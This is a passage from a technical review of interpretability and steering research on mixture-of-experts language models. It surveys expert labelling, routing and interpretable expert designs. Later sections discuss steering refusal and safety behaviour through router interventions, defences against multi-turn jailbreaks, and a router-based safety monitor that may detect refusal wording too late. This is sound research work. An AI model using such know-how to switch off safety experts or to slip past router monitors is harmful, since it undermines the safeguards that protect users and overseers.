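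That comparison still gives OLMoE more candidates, because it has 1,024 experts to choose from and OLMo-7B has 32 layers. A stricter test would sort a dense model's tokens into 64 groups per layer, train probes within each group, and select the best probe on separate tokens. If OLMoE still did better, the advantage would have to come from the experts themselves.

### One sentence per expert

Herbst and colleagues went on to label whole experts. They ranked snippets of text by the largest update that the expert made to the residual stream:

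$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|_2$$

Here $x$ runs over the tokens of snippet $s$, and $g_i$ is the router's weight for expert $E_i$. A language model read 20 high-ranking snippets and the tokens that the expert promoted most, then wrote a one-sentence label. To test the label, a language model had to distinguish 10 other high-ranking snippets from 10 that belonged to other experts in the same layer.

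They labelled all experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. One expert in an early layer of OLMoE helps complete chemical names with endings such as "-amine", and one in a late layer of Qwen3 responds to Iran's provinces, counties and districts.

One failed label described an OLMoE expert as predicting the second half of common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The other snippets included the start of "Answers", the start of "jungle" and the drive letter in a file path. The label missed most of the new examples and had an F1 of 0.46. A better label might mention completing strings from their first characters, but the snippets could also reflect several unrelated jobs.

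Even successful labels describe only an expert's strongest examples. Herbst and colleagues searched two million tokens and kept the 40 strongest snippets for each expert. An OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of those tokens on average, so a label can fit all 40 snippets and still be a poor description of what the expert usually does.

To check whether the labels predict effects on the output, they wrote sentences in which a labelled expert should promote a certain word. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should act at the second "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word's logit. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight.

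OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and all others contribute exactly zero, so any expert that the router selects and that raises the logit at all will be in the top eight. The result therefore mostly confirms that the label predicts when the router selects the expert. This is still useful, since the router would select a random expert only 12.5% of the time.

The control is much weaker. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert chosen at random. Herbst and colleagues call the experiment causal, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on the experts, because they calculated contributions without removing any experts.

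Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without labels, by grouping the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and comparing the words each OLMoE expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts deviated much more from the average with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But splitting a cluster into smaller ones can't reduce the measured deviation, so some increase is likely for almost any expert. An expert with several narrow, unrelated jobs would also show the same pattern as an expert with one.

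### Routing follows the model's own similarities

A router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that such a linear map gives similar scores to similar vectors:

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

Here $P$ is the router's matrix and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two tokens. They derived a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models. But very different vectors can also get similar scores. OLMoE's router turns a 2,048-dimensional vector into 64 scores, so it ignores at least 1,984 dimensions.

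Experts therefore specialise to the extent that the model's vectors group tokens usefully, and these groups need not match human categories. Wang and colleagues tested this with 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and identified the experts that together did 80% of the processing for each one. The overlap between two solutions is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has 20 experts and they share 15, the overlap is 15 out of 25, or 60%.

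Solutions to the same problem by different models had an overlap of about 60% in the experts used, roughly the same as solutions by one model to different problems. Two solutions by the same model to the same problem overlapped much more. This is evidence against experts for particular mathematical problems, but not strong evidence against experts with narrow jobs such as closing brackets, because two models can solve a problem with different words, notation and amounts of explanation, and so need different experts. All the texts were about mathematics, so the test provides little evidence about experts for other subjects.

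Another finding is harder to reconcile with fixed labels for experts. The late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used almost the same experts to process a difficult exam question as to process a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. The pattern changed once the model began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by how much they were used on a single paragraph. The loss on prompts from four subjects rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers.

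Herbst and colleagues based their labels on snippets of existing text, so an expert may do a different job when the model generates text. However, the effect varies between models. Wang and colleagues found no comparable collapse in a version of ERNIE without reasoning training, and removing the chat format reduced the collapse in gpt-oss-20b.

They also examined how load balancing affects the router's choices. In gpt-oss-20b, the vectors of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers, and the router learned to ignore the direction they share, which would otherwise send most of the tokens to the same experts. The router in Trinity-Mini-Base, whose developers balanced the load without an extra training loss, did not ignore this direction. The tokens of a text may share information about its subject, so a router that ignores what they share could be worse at separating subjects.

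### Experts with overlapping inputs

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, asked whether each expert handles its own region of the model's vectors. For every expert with enough tokens, they found the 128 directions that best describe how its inputs vary. They did the same for small neighbourhoods of similar tokens within one expert, then compared the distances:

$$\text{ESSI} = \frac{\text{average distance between two experts}}{\text{average distance between an expert and its own neighbourhoods}}$$

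The Expert Subspace Separation Index (ESSI) would be well above 1 if each expert had its own region. In 18 layers of six models, it ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969, so inputs to two different experts differ about as much as inputs to the same expert.

The router's choice still matters. Tian and colleagues swapped a token's experts for others that receive similar numbers of tokens. The replacements' directions left more of the token's vector unexplained in all 18 layers, with a median increase of 28%. They also found that adding the experts the router ranked lower to those it ranked higher improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons. The other 15 were inconclusive.

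This rules out experts with completely separate inputs, at least along the directions measured, but experts could still have jobs that can be named. Tian and colleagues calculated the index from inputs alone, and two experts can receive similar vectors and still write different updates. The index also doesn't measure differences between the experts' average inputs.

### Unrelated topics in one expert

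Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) make the most direct challenge in *RouterInterp*, where they argue that an expert serves many narrow, largely unrelated topics. For example, one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to punctuation in code and formulas, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

They used SAEs on the residual stream to find which features lead the router to select an expert. A feature favours an expert if removing it would lower that expert's score relative to the score needed for selection. For each expert, they took the 20 most important features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning.

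An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it covered a single topic, and into about 16.6 if they were random. The averages were 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, so experts are more coherent than random collections of features but far from having a single topic.

The true number of unrelated jobs may be lower than 11, because the test is strict in some ways. With 50 clusters, a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several. The count also weights every feature equally, whether it accounts for most of an expert's work or rarely matters. And Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to only one expert, which could scatter related features among the eight experts that OLMoE uses together. These objections don't explain why one expert handles both bruises and diodes, though.

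They offer two reasons why training would produce such mixtures. First, topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, just as rarely active features can share neurons. Second, load balancing may contribute, because if a training batch contains only a few subjects, spreading its tokens over all experts splits up each subject. The second reason is uncertain for OLMoE, whose batches contained four million tokens and probably covered many subjects.

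RouterInterp turns these features into labels. For each expert, it gives a language model examples for up to 45 features. The feature is active in every example, but only some of the examples reached the expert. The model then writes a label for the expert, which can list several unrelated uses. Lasy and colleagues tested whether a language model could use the label to predict when the router selects the expert, and ran the same test on labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method. The table shows the average F1.

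| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| One-sentence labels, Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The one-sentence labels did worse on OLMoE than a plain list of tokens, and 19% of them scored zero. The drop from above 0.8 has several causes. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative ones. A label that matches 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives has an F1 of 0.84 in the first test and 0.68 in the second. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter judge and drew positives from all text that reached the expert, not just the strongest examples. One-sentence labels therefore describe an expert's ordinary work poorly,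 but may still describe its strongest effects.

RouterInterp's labels are unreliable. On gpt-oss-20b, about half of their positive predictions were wrong, and they missed more than a third of the cases. Longer descriptions help, but with diminishing returns. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to a description and only 0.03 to its score.

These results do show that SAEs can help with MoE models. A linear classifier that used all of a token's active SAE features predicted the router's choices with an F1 of 0.74 in one layer of OLMoE and 0.73 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. A classifier that used the same number of individual residual-stream dimensions scored 0.67 and 0.59. However, the SAE has to reconstruct the activations accurately. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where its reconstruction was least accurate, individual dimensions predicted the router's choices better than SAE features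 did.

With only one SAE feature per token, the F1 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.73 to 0.19, so the router seems to respond to many features at once. Because these SAEs read the residual stream before the expert layer, they help explain why a token reaches an expert, but not what the expert computes. Transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation with sparse features, are better suited to explaining that computation.

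### Where the findings conflict

Many of these results are compatible because they concern different parts of the layer. Herbst and colleagues' probes test neurons inside an expert, and their labels are based on the expert's strongest outputs. The other three studies mainly examine the router's choices or the vectors used to make them. An expert could have one neuron that responds only to bruises and another that responds only to diodes. It would then pass the single-neuron test for both concepts, but an accurate label for the whole expert would have to mention both.

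In the toy model, features in the same expert interfere only when they occur together, so unrelated topics interfere least when combined. This gives a reason to expect clean neurons inside experts alongside mixed topics across experts, and both could have the same cause.

The main disagreement is about whether findings about neurons carry over to experts. Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert will have a coherent job if its neurons are clean and the router sends it a related family of tokens. RouterInterp's clusters contradict the second condition in OLMoE, one of the models Herbst and colleagues labelled. On the evidence so far, a single sentence can describe what an expert does at its strongest, but usually not everything it does.

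The experts could still have coherent jobs if tokens on unrelated topics need the same operation. For example, tokens about bruises and diodes might both require completing a technical term from its first syllable. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Researchers could test it by collecting random tokens that reach an expert and comparing the updates it writes. If updates for different topics look alike or promote the same kind of word, the expert does one job on many topics.

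An auditor who switches off an expert labelled "injuries" might also change how the model handles circuit diagrams, so auditors should test a label on ordinary text from many subjects before acting on it.

### Sets of experts

Even perfect labels for single experts would leave much to explain, because the layer adds up the outputs of several. OLMoE picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, which allows

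$$\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

different sets, or about 4.4 billion in each layer. Every single expert belongs to 553 million of them. Most of these sets may never occur, but the router can draw far more distinctions than 64 labels can express.

A set of experts can also indicate a topic more precisely than any one expert in it. Suppose expert A responds to injuries or electronic components, and expert B responds to electronic components or place names. Neither label identifies the topic on its own, but if the router selects both experts, electronic components are the most likely reason. Someone who reads the labels one by one would miss this.

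Despite the number of sets, one can in principle explain the layer by studying each expert separately and adding up the results, because an expert's output depends on the token's vector and not on which other experts run. That requires knowing what each expert does for each kind of token it receives, which would take much more than a sentence to describe. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying the sets that occur, or the sequence of experts a token passes through from layer to layer, but have not yet tried either. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the experts in a set will be hard to tell apart by their inputs, so such a study would also have to compare their outputs.

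## Changing behaviour by switching or steering experts

An expert can affect a behaviour even if nobody can describe in a sentence what it does. One could therefore control a mixture-of-experts model by finding experts that the router picks more often in one situation than in another, then making the router use or avoid them. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called SteerMoE, which adjusts only the router's scores while the model runs and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

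### Finding experts by comparing two sets of prompts

One of SteerMoE's tasks is document faithfulness, which requires a model to follow a supplied document even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, when a document stated that Google developed the iPod, Qwen3-30B-A3B named Apple without steering and Google with steering.

To find the relevant experts, Fayyaz and colleagues took questions about Wikipedia passages and ran each one through the model twice, once after its passage and once alone. They counted how often the router picked each expert on the tokens of the question, which are the same in both runs. An expert's score is the difference between the two rates:

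$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{\text{with}}}{N^{\text{with}}} - \frac{A_i^{\text{without}}}{N^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the number of tokens for which the router picked expert $i$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens.

Suppose the questions have 10,000 tokens in total, and the router picks an expert for 1,800 of them with the passage and 600 without it. The rates are 18% and 6%, so $\Delta$ is 0.12, and the expert is a candidate for switching on. If another expert goes from 1 token to 50, its rate rises fiftyfold, but its $\Delta$ is only 0.0049. Ranking experts by the difference instead of the ratio keeps rarely used ones from reaching the top of the list by chance.

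SteerMoE then changes the router's scores at every token. It sets the score of an expert to be activated slightly above the highest in the layer, and the score of an expert to be deactivated slightly below the lowest. The router still picks its usual number of experts. With a margin of 0.01, a forced expert gets about 1% more weight than the expert that originally scored highest, so the other selected experts still contribute.

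An expert can score high without making the model faithful. Adding a passage also puts the question later in the text and after related words, and some experts may respond to those changes. Only switching the experts and measuring the effect can show whether they influence faithfulness.

### Gains and costs of SteerMoE

Fayyaz and colleagues tested six models on five faithfulness benchmarks. Some of the benchmark documents contained false facts, while others lacked the answer or contradicted one another. Steering generally improved accuracy, by up to 27 percentage points. The table shows how many experts they switched.

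| Model | Experts used per token | Forced on | Forced off | Share of all experts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 5 | 100 | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 10 | 50 | 8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 10 | 100 | 43% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 10 | 75 | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0 | 500 | 8% |

Most of these interventions switch experts off. Forcing an expert on makes it process every token, including those where its output doesn't help, whereas switching one off lets the router choose among the rest. In Qwen3, forcing experts on made the text less fluent much sooner than switching them off did.

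In Mixtral, the intervention changed more than two fifths of all experts, so these results are not evidence that a handful of experts control faithfulness. The study also did not test the same number of randomly chosen experts, so it does not show how much the choice of experts matters.

Fayyaz and colleagues checked for side effects with MCTest, a reading comprehension test, and found that accuracy changed little. But MCTest also supplies the text that contains the answer, so a model that relies more on documents should do well on it. They did not test questions that the model has to answer from memory, without a document, where damage is more likely.

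### Whether the choice of expert matters

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, compared chosen experts with random ones. For a set of example tokens, they found the expert that the router most often ranked first in each layer. They then raised these experts' scores, mostly in the middle layers, while the model wrote, and repeated the experiment with one random expert per layer.

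In Python code, a colon after a variable's name usually precedes a type, such as "int". Making Qwen3-30B-A3B use the experts typical of colons in clock times raised the share of digits in its output from 9% to 79%. With random experts, the share was 2%.

Changing the topic was much harder. Using the experts typical of Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as using random experts did, but their probability was still less than 1%, and the text barely changed. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%, and Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits persist because each digit makes another more likely. They suspect that words about a topic do not reinforce themselves this way, but did not test this directly.

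The intervention also gave the chosen experts a weight of about 0.96, whereas the router's first choice normally gets about 0.42. With the weight set to 0.42, the religious experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as without steering. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts that the router used as often as the religious ones, or whose output was as large, did not reproduce the full effect.

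Steering towards religion had some effect on Qwen1.5-MoE but none on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's shared experts are part of the reason, but the models differ in many other ways.

### Masks learned from the router's scores

SteerMoE counts only which experts the router selects, so it ignores an expert that often just misses selection. In *MASCing* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues use the router's scores for all experts instead. Their method has four steps:

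1. Record the scores of every expert for every token in many prompts, and note whether the model then showed the target behaviour.
2. Train a small recurrent network to predict the behaviour from these scores.
3. Search for a fixed shift for each expert's score that makes this network predict the desired behaviour. A penalty pushes most shifts towards zero, and the method then removes the small ones. The remaining shifts form the mask.
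4. Add the mask to the model's router scores while it reads the prompt. The router works normally while the model writes its answer.

For expert $e$ in layer $l$, the new score is

$$g'_{l,e} = g_{l,e} + \alpha\,\sigma_l\,S_{l,e}$$

where $S_{l,e}$ is the mask's entry, $\sigma_l$ the usual spread of scores in that layer and $\alpha$ the strength.

With $\alpha = 1$, a spread of 0.8 and a mask entry of 0.5, the expert's score rises by 0.4. If the expert scores 1.2 and the last expert to be selected scores 1.5, the mask raises the 1.2 to 1.6 and the router selects the expert. If it scores only 0.3 on another token, its score rises to 0.7 and the router still leaves it out. SteerMoE would force the expert on in both cases.

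One of the masks makes models avoid taking sides on political survey questions. Across four models, the share of questions on which they took no position rose from 31.8% to 75.4%. The increase ranged from 17 percentage points in Mixtral to 64 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models also declined to answer harmless non-political questions more often, by 2.5 percentage points on average.

Another mask protects against users who spread a harmful request over several turns. Across seven models, it raised the share of such conversations with no unsafe answer from 52.5% to 83.9%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.3 percentage points.

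On tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, the masks lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. The largest losses, just over 5 points, came from the defensive masks for Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE. Both models use only two experts per token, so replacing one changes half of the experts used, compared with an eighth in Qwen3, which uses eight.

The strength of the mask also has to be right. In Qwen3, the political mask had almost no effect up to a strength of 0.75, but at 1.25 the model took no position on 90.8% of the questions. At 1.5, its refusal rate on harmless questions had risen by 50 percentage points, and at 2, more than a fifth of its answers were incoherent.

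Te Lintelo and colleagues tested whether the mask had found the right experts by moving its entries to other experts in the same layers. The table shows how often the models behaved as intended, in percent.

| Behaviour and model | No mask | MASCing | Entries moved within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political position, Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.3 | 78.1 | 58.9 |
| No political position, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.2 | 84.3 | 27.6 |
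| Safe conversation, Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6 | 80.8 | 56.3 |
| Safe conversation, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2 | 89.2 | 45.7 |

In three of the four cases, most or all of the effect depended on which experts were chosen. But in Phi-3.5-MoE, the moved political mask kept more than half of the gain. Disturbing the router in the right layers may sometimes be enough to change a behaviour, so studies of expert steering need this control.

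A network can also predict the behaviour well and still identify the wrong experts, just as a successful probe may not identify the parts of a model that cause a behaviour. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained the small network on tokens in random order, its accuracy fell by only 1.7 to 8 percentage points, but its masks worked 17 to 50 percentage points less often.

In the MASCing paper's direct comparison on multi-turn conversations, SteerMoE reached 58.4%, only slightly above the 52.5% of the unsteered models. Forcing MASCing's chosen experts on or off, as SteerMoE does, gave 69.0%. By this measure, MASCing's gentler shift accounts for about 15 points of its lead, and the other differences, including which experts it finds, account for about 10. The comparison favours MASCing, which was designed for long conversations and tuned for each model. It does not show which method would do better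 on document faithfulness.

### Where the refusal signal is

Changing a behaviour through the router does not show where in the network the model produces it. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) examines this for refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. It measures how much an intervention based on the whole residual stream changes refusal, then tests how much of that effect an intervention based only on expert outputs can reproduce.

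A single expert reproduced 78% of the effect on average at its best location, but only 54% at the layer and token position used in the residual stream test. Combining all the experts in that layer did not help much, and no method limited to that location exceeded 61% on average. At least part of the signal there must therefore come from attention or earlier layers, whose outputs the residual stream also contains.

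At the fixed location, the experts reproduced 76% of the effect without a system prompt, but only 46% with one containing safety instructions. An expert that seems central to refusal under one system prompt may therefore matter less under another.

These results do not support the idea that refusal is located in one expert or in a small fixed group. Even the 78% may overstate the experts' role, because it comes from the best candidate in a search. An expert also computes its output from the residual stream, so it may be passing on a signal that earlier layers produced.

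Marbut and colleagues also looked for experts that the router picks more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. These experts did not reliably show where the effective refusal signal is. So a difference in how often the router picks an expert, which SteerMoE uses to find its experts, does not necessarily show where the model computes a behaviour.

### What the router adds to ordinary steering

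At a single token, switching experts changes what the layer adds to the residual stream by

$$\delta(x) = \sum_i g'_i E_i(x) - \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$$

where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the experts' weights before and after the switch. The effect on the rest of the model is the same as adding the vector $\delta(x)$ at that point. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, $\delta(x)$ depends on the token.

The router therefore lets researchers choose among computations the model has already learned, a control that dense models lack. But this choice affects later layers only through the residual stream, which researchers can also change directly in a dense model. Routing is also limited to what the experts can produce. Under the steering protocol in *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), researchers can force on at most four experts per layer in GPT-OSS-120B, and the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B keeps running whatever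 the router does.

Models can also change their behaviour without changing experts much. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's probabilities for coding and translation requests with and without added text that made the model refuse. On a scale where 0 means identical routing, the added text changed routing by 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation, far less than the difference between the two tasks. Routing depended more on the subject of the request than on the kind of response. SteerMoE and MASCing can still work, because forcing a change in routing may produce a behaviour in a way the model does not normally use.

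In mixture-of-experts models, ordinary steering vectors can change which experts the router picks as a side effect. If the router's matrix is $R$, adding a vector $u$ changes its scores by $Ru$. RARE removes the part of $u$ that changes these scores. For example, if the router uses only the first of three dimensions, RARE turns (0.5, 2, 1) into (0, 2, 1). It also corrects the router's input in some later layers, since steering could affect routing there too.

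Zhang and colleagues compared RARE with RepE, an established method for steering with a fixed direction. The table gives averages over six models, in percent. The truthfulness test measures how often a model ranks the true answer first among several. In the fact-editing test, an edit succeeds if the model ranks the new, false fact above the old one, and a neighbouring fact should not change.

| Method | Truthfulness | Edited fact preferred | Neighbouring fact kept |
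|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0 | 16.8 | 85.0 |
| RepE | 42.2 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
| RARE, difference of averages | 46.5 | 80.4 | 13.8 |
| RARE, linear discriminant | 55.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| RARE, best overall version | 58.6 | 96.3 | 22.9 |

The version of RARE that calculates its steering direction as a difference of averages, as contrastive activation addition does, improved truthfulness by only 4.3 points over RepE. The larger gains came from more elaborate ways of calculating the direction, so protecting the router does not explain all of RARE's advantage. Protecting the router also does not prevent side effects, since all three versions changed neighbouring facts far more often than RepE did.

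Marbut and colleagues found that an ordinary residual-stream direction still changed refusal behaviour despite routing, even in Mixtral and GPT-OSS-20B, where RepE did poorly. How researchers choose the direction may therefore matter more than whether it disturbs the router.

Zhang and colleagues also ran SteerMoE and RepE on the same six models, but only to test how they handle harmful requests. SteerMoE changed this behaviour more than RepE did, and both lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by similar amounts. Average accuracy was 77.8% without steering, 65.7% with RepE and 64.5% with SteerMoE. SteerMoE's 13-point drop is much larger than the small changes Fayyaz and colleagues saw on MCTest, though they were steering for faithfulness. These studies don't compare the two methods on faithfulness or truthfulness, so it remains unclear whether switching experts is a better way to improve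 either.

### Side effects on other tasks

Intervening on an expert that serves several purposes can also affect subjects unrelated to the target. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted the experts typical of words about nature in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the odds of religious words rose about fivefold compared with promoting random experts, while words about nature became less likely. Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded both strongly and specifically.

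Average scores can hide such damage. If accuracy in one of MMLU's 57 subjects fell by 50 points, the average over subjects would fall by less than one point. Someone who switches off an expert with mixed topics, such as the gpt-oss-20b expert for injuries and electronic components, should therefore check each subject's score.

If safety behaviour depends on a few experts, it is easier both to monitor and to damage. Monitoring would take little computation, because software only has to record the router's choices. However, in Qwen3, the word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts that Fayyaz and colleagues associated most strongly with safe answers. A monitor that tracks these experts may therefore detect the wording of a refusal after it has begun, and miss the earlier computation that led to it.

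## Expert layers designed to be readable

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, training determines how work is divided among the experts, and anyone who switches experts has to work with that division. Several groups have redesigned the expert layer so that each part is more likely to have one recognisable function. Neurons in standard experts already seem to respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense layers, so a fair test compares such a design with both standard experts and a dense model.

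### Monet's 262,144 experts per layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, argue that experts mix unrelated topics because a layer has too few of them. Monet has 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing each one separately would take too much memory, so the model assembles them from parts. In the horizontal version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and expert $(i,j)$ combines one of each:

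$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Doubling the number of halves quadruples the number of experts. The vertical version instead splits each expert lengthwise into a left and a right part. Training adds two terms to the usual loss, one to spread tokens evenly over the parts and one to penalise the router when no part scores clearly highest for a token.

The experts are not fully independent. If the router picks first halves 3 and 8 and second halves 20 and 41, it activates all four combinations, whether or not each is useful. In the example Park and colleagues publish with their code, 11 experts are active for the token "of" and 102 for "County", so explaining a single token can still require many labels.

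Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and trained dense Llama-style models on the same data. With no examples in the prompt, the vertical version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.0 points below the dense models, averaged over eight benchmarks, and the horizontal version scored 1.7 to 2.1 points below. With five examples, the gaps were 0.7 to 1.7 points for the vertical version and 2.6 to 3.2 points for the horizontal one. The Monet models had 8–10% more parameters than the dense ones, so the gaps would be slightly larger at equal size.

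The evidence that people can read Monet's experts consists mostly of examples. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". Other labels are less convincing. The expert for chemical compounds also responds to "Formula F2", so it may partly detect letters followed by numbers. A chat version of Monet described the cartilage expert's topic as a thin protective membrane, among other things. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the quality of such descriptions.

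One study measured the effect of deleting experts that specialise in a school or university subject. It assigned an expert to a subject if the router favoured that expert at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other. Deleting a subject's experts lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 2.7 points in that subject and 0.2 points in the other 13. Suppressing subject-specific neurons in a dense model of similar size lowered it by 2.2 points in the target subject and 1.1 in the others.

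Monet's deletions were therefore more selective, but they also removed less, about 2.2% of experts per subject compared with 6% of neurons in the dense model. There was also little knowledge to delete, since Monet-1.4B scored 34–35% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

The results for programming languages are clearer. In a version of Monet trained on code, deleting the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, but lowered the average for five other languages by only 1.1. Deleting the experts for each of the other languages lowered the share solved in that language by between 9.1 and 26.6 points.

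### MoE-X and sparse neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, focus on neurons instead of whole experts. They point out that an expert layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer with most of its neurons switched off. For example, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each form a layer of 16,384 neurons. If the router picks two experts, at most 4,096 of those neurons can be active. Yang and colleagues expect this combination of width and sparse activity to reduce superposition.

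Their model, MoE-X, changes a standard expert layer in two ways. The experts use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to exactly zero. The router also prefers experts that will have few active neurons, and it estimates this number without running them:

$$\text{active neurons in expert } j \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of neurons in the expert, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the estimated mean and spread of their values before ReLU, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For experts with 2,048 neurons, a ratio $\mu_j/\sigma_j$ of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of 0 gives 1,024, so the router would choose the expert with the ratio of −1.

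Yang and colleagues trained small models on written records of chess games and measured their interpretability against the board position, which provides a correct answer. Coverage is the F1 of the best single neuron for each property of the board, averaged across properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. The complete designs had similar validation losses (0.210 to 0.213).

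| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 design | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard experts with the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Standard experts with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Standard experts account for almost all the gain in coverage and more than half the gain in reconstruction. Most of the rest comes from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The new router adds only about 0.01 to each score on top of ReLU. But adding ReLU to a dense model lowered both scores.

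The expert models also had four times as many neurons as the dense one, which favours them on coverage because the measure uses the best neuron for each property. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons in the layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that width matters even without experts. Yang and colleagues also started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, so it may have had extra training.

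On ordinary text, MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models trained on the same data. On web text, the small version scored 19.4 against GPT-2's 22.8, and the medium version 14.8 against 17.2. But MoE-X also used more parameters per token (180 and 555 million, against 124 and 354 million), so these results don't show that making a model interpretable leaves its performance intact. Compared with standard expert models of the same size, MoE-X did worse in five of eight comparisons and better in three, so the new design seems to reduce performance only slightly.

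The interpretability score for text measures how well a language model can describe what activates a neuron and then use that description to predict whether new passages will activate it. The small MoE-X roughly matched sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, and the medium MoE-X did better. The medium MoE-X is also a larger model, so its design may not be the only reason for the improvement.

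### Experts with one input and one output direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made each expert as small as possible. A rank-one expert reads the token's vector along one direction and writes along another:

$$E_i(h) = u_i\,\text{SiLU}(d_i \cdot h)$$

Their models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers. During training, the model learns one centroid for each expert in a 64-dimensional space. The router maps the token's vector into this space and picks the experts whose centroids point in the most similar direction.

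A centroid is a list of 64 numbers, so finding out which tokens its expert will receive requires checking which tokens lie near it. The study's word labels come instead from the expert's output direction $u_i$. Multiplying $u_i$ by the model's output matrix shows which words the expert promotes, such as "before", "after" and "earlier". This works for any rank-one expert, whatever the routing rule.

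Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts monosemantic by construction, but one output direction can still promote unrelated words. When they inspected the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most, only about 15% of the experts had a single clear category, and 65% were moderately polysemantic.

They tested the labels with several interventions:

- Moving the token's position towards the centroid of an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. The effect was 56% for geographic words, about 20% for military and legal words and 3% for social words.
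- Blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7% and of geographic words by 23.2%. It had almost no effect for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover", because the router rarely chose those experts.
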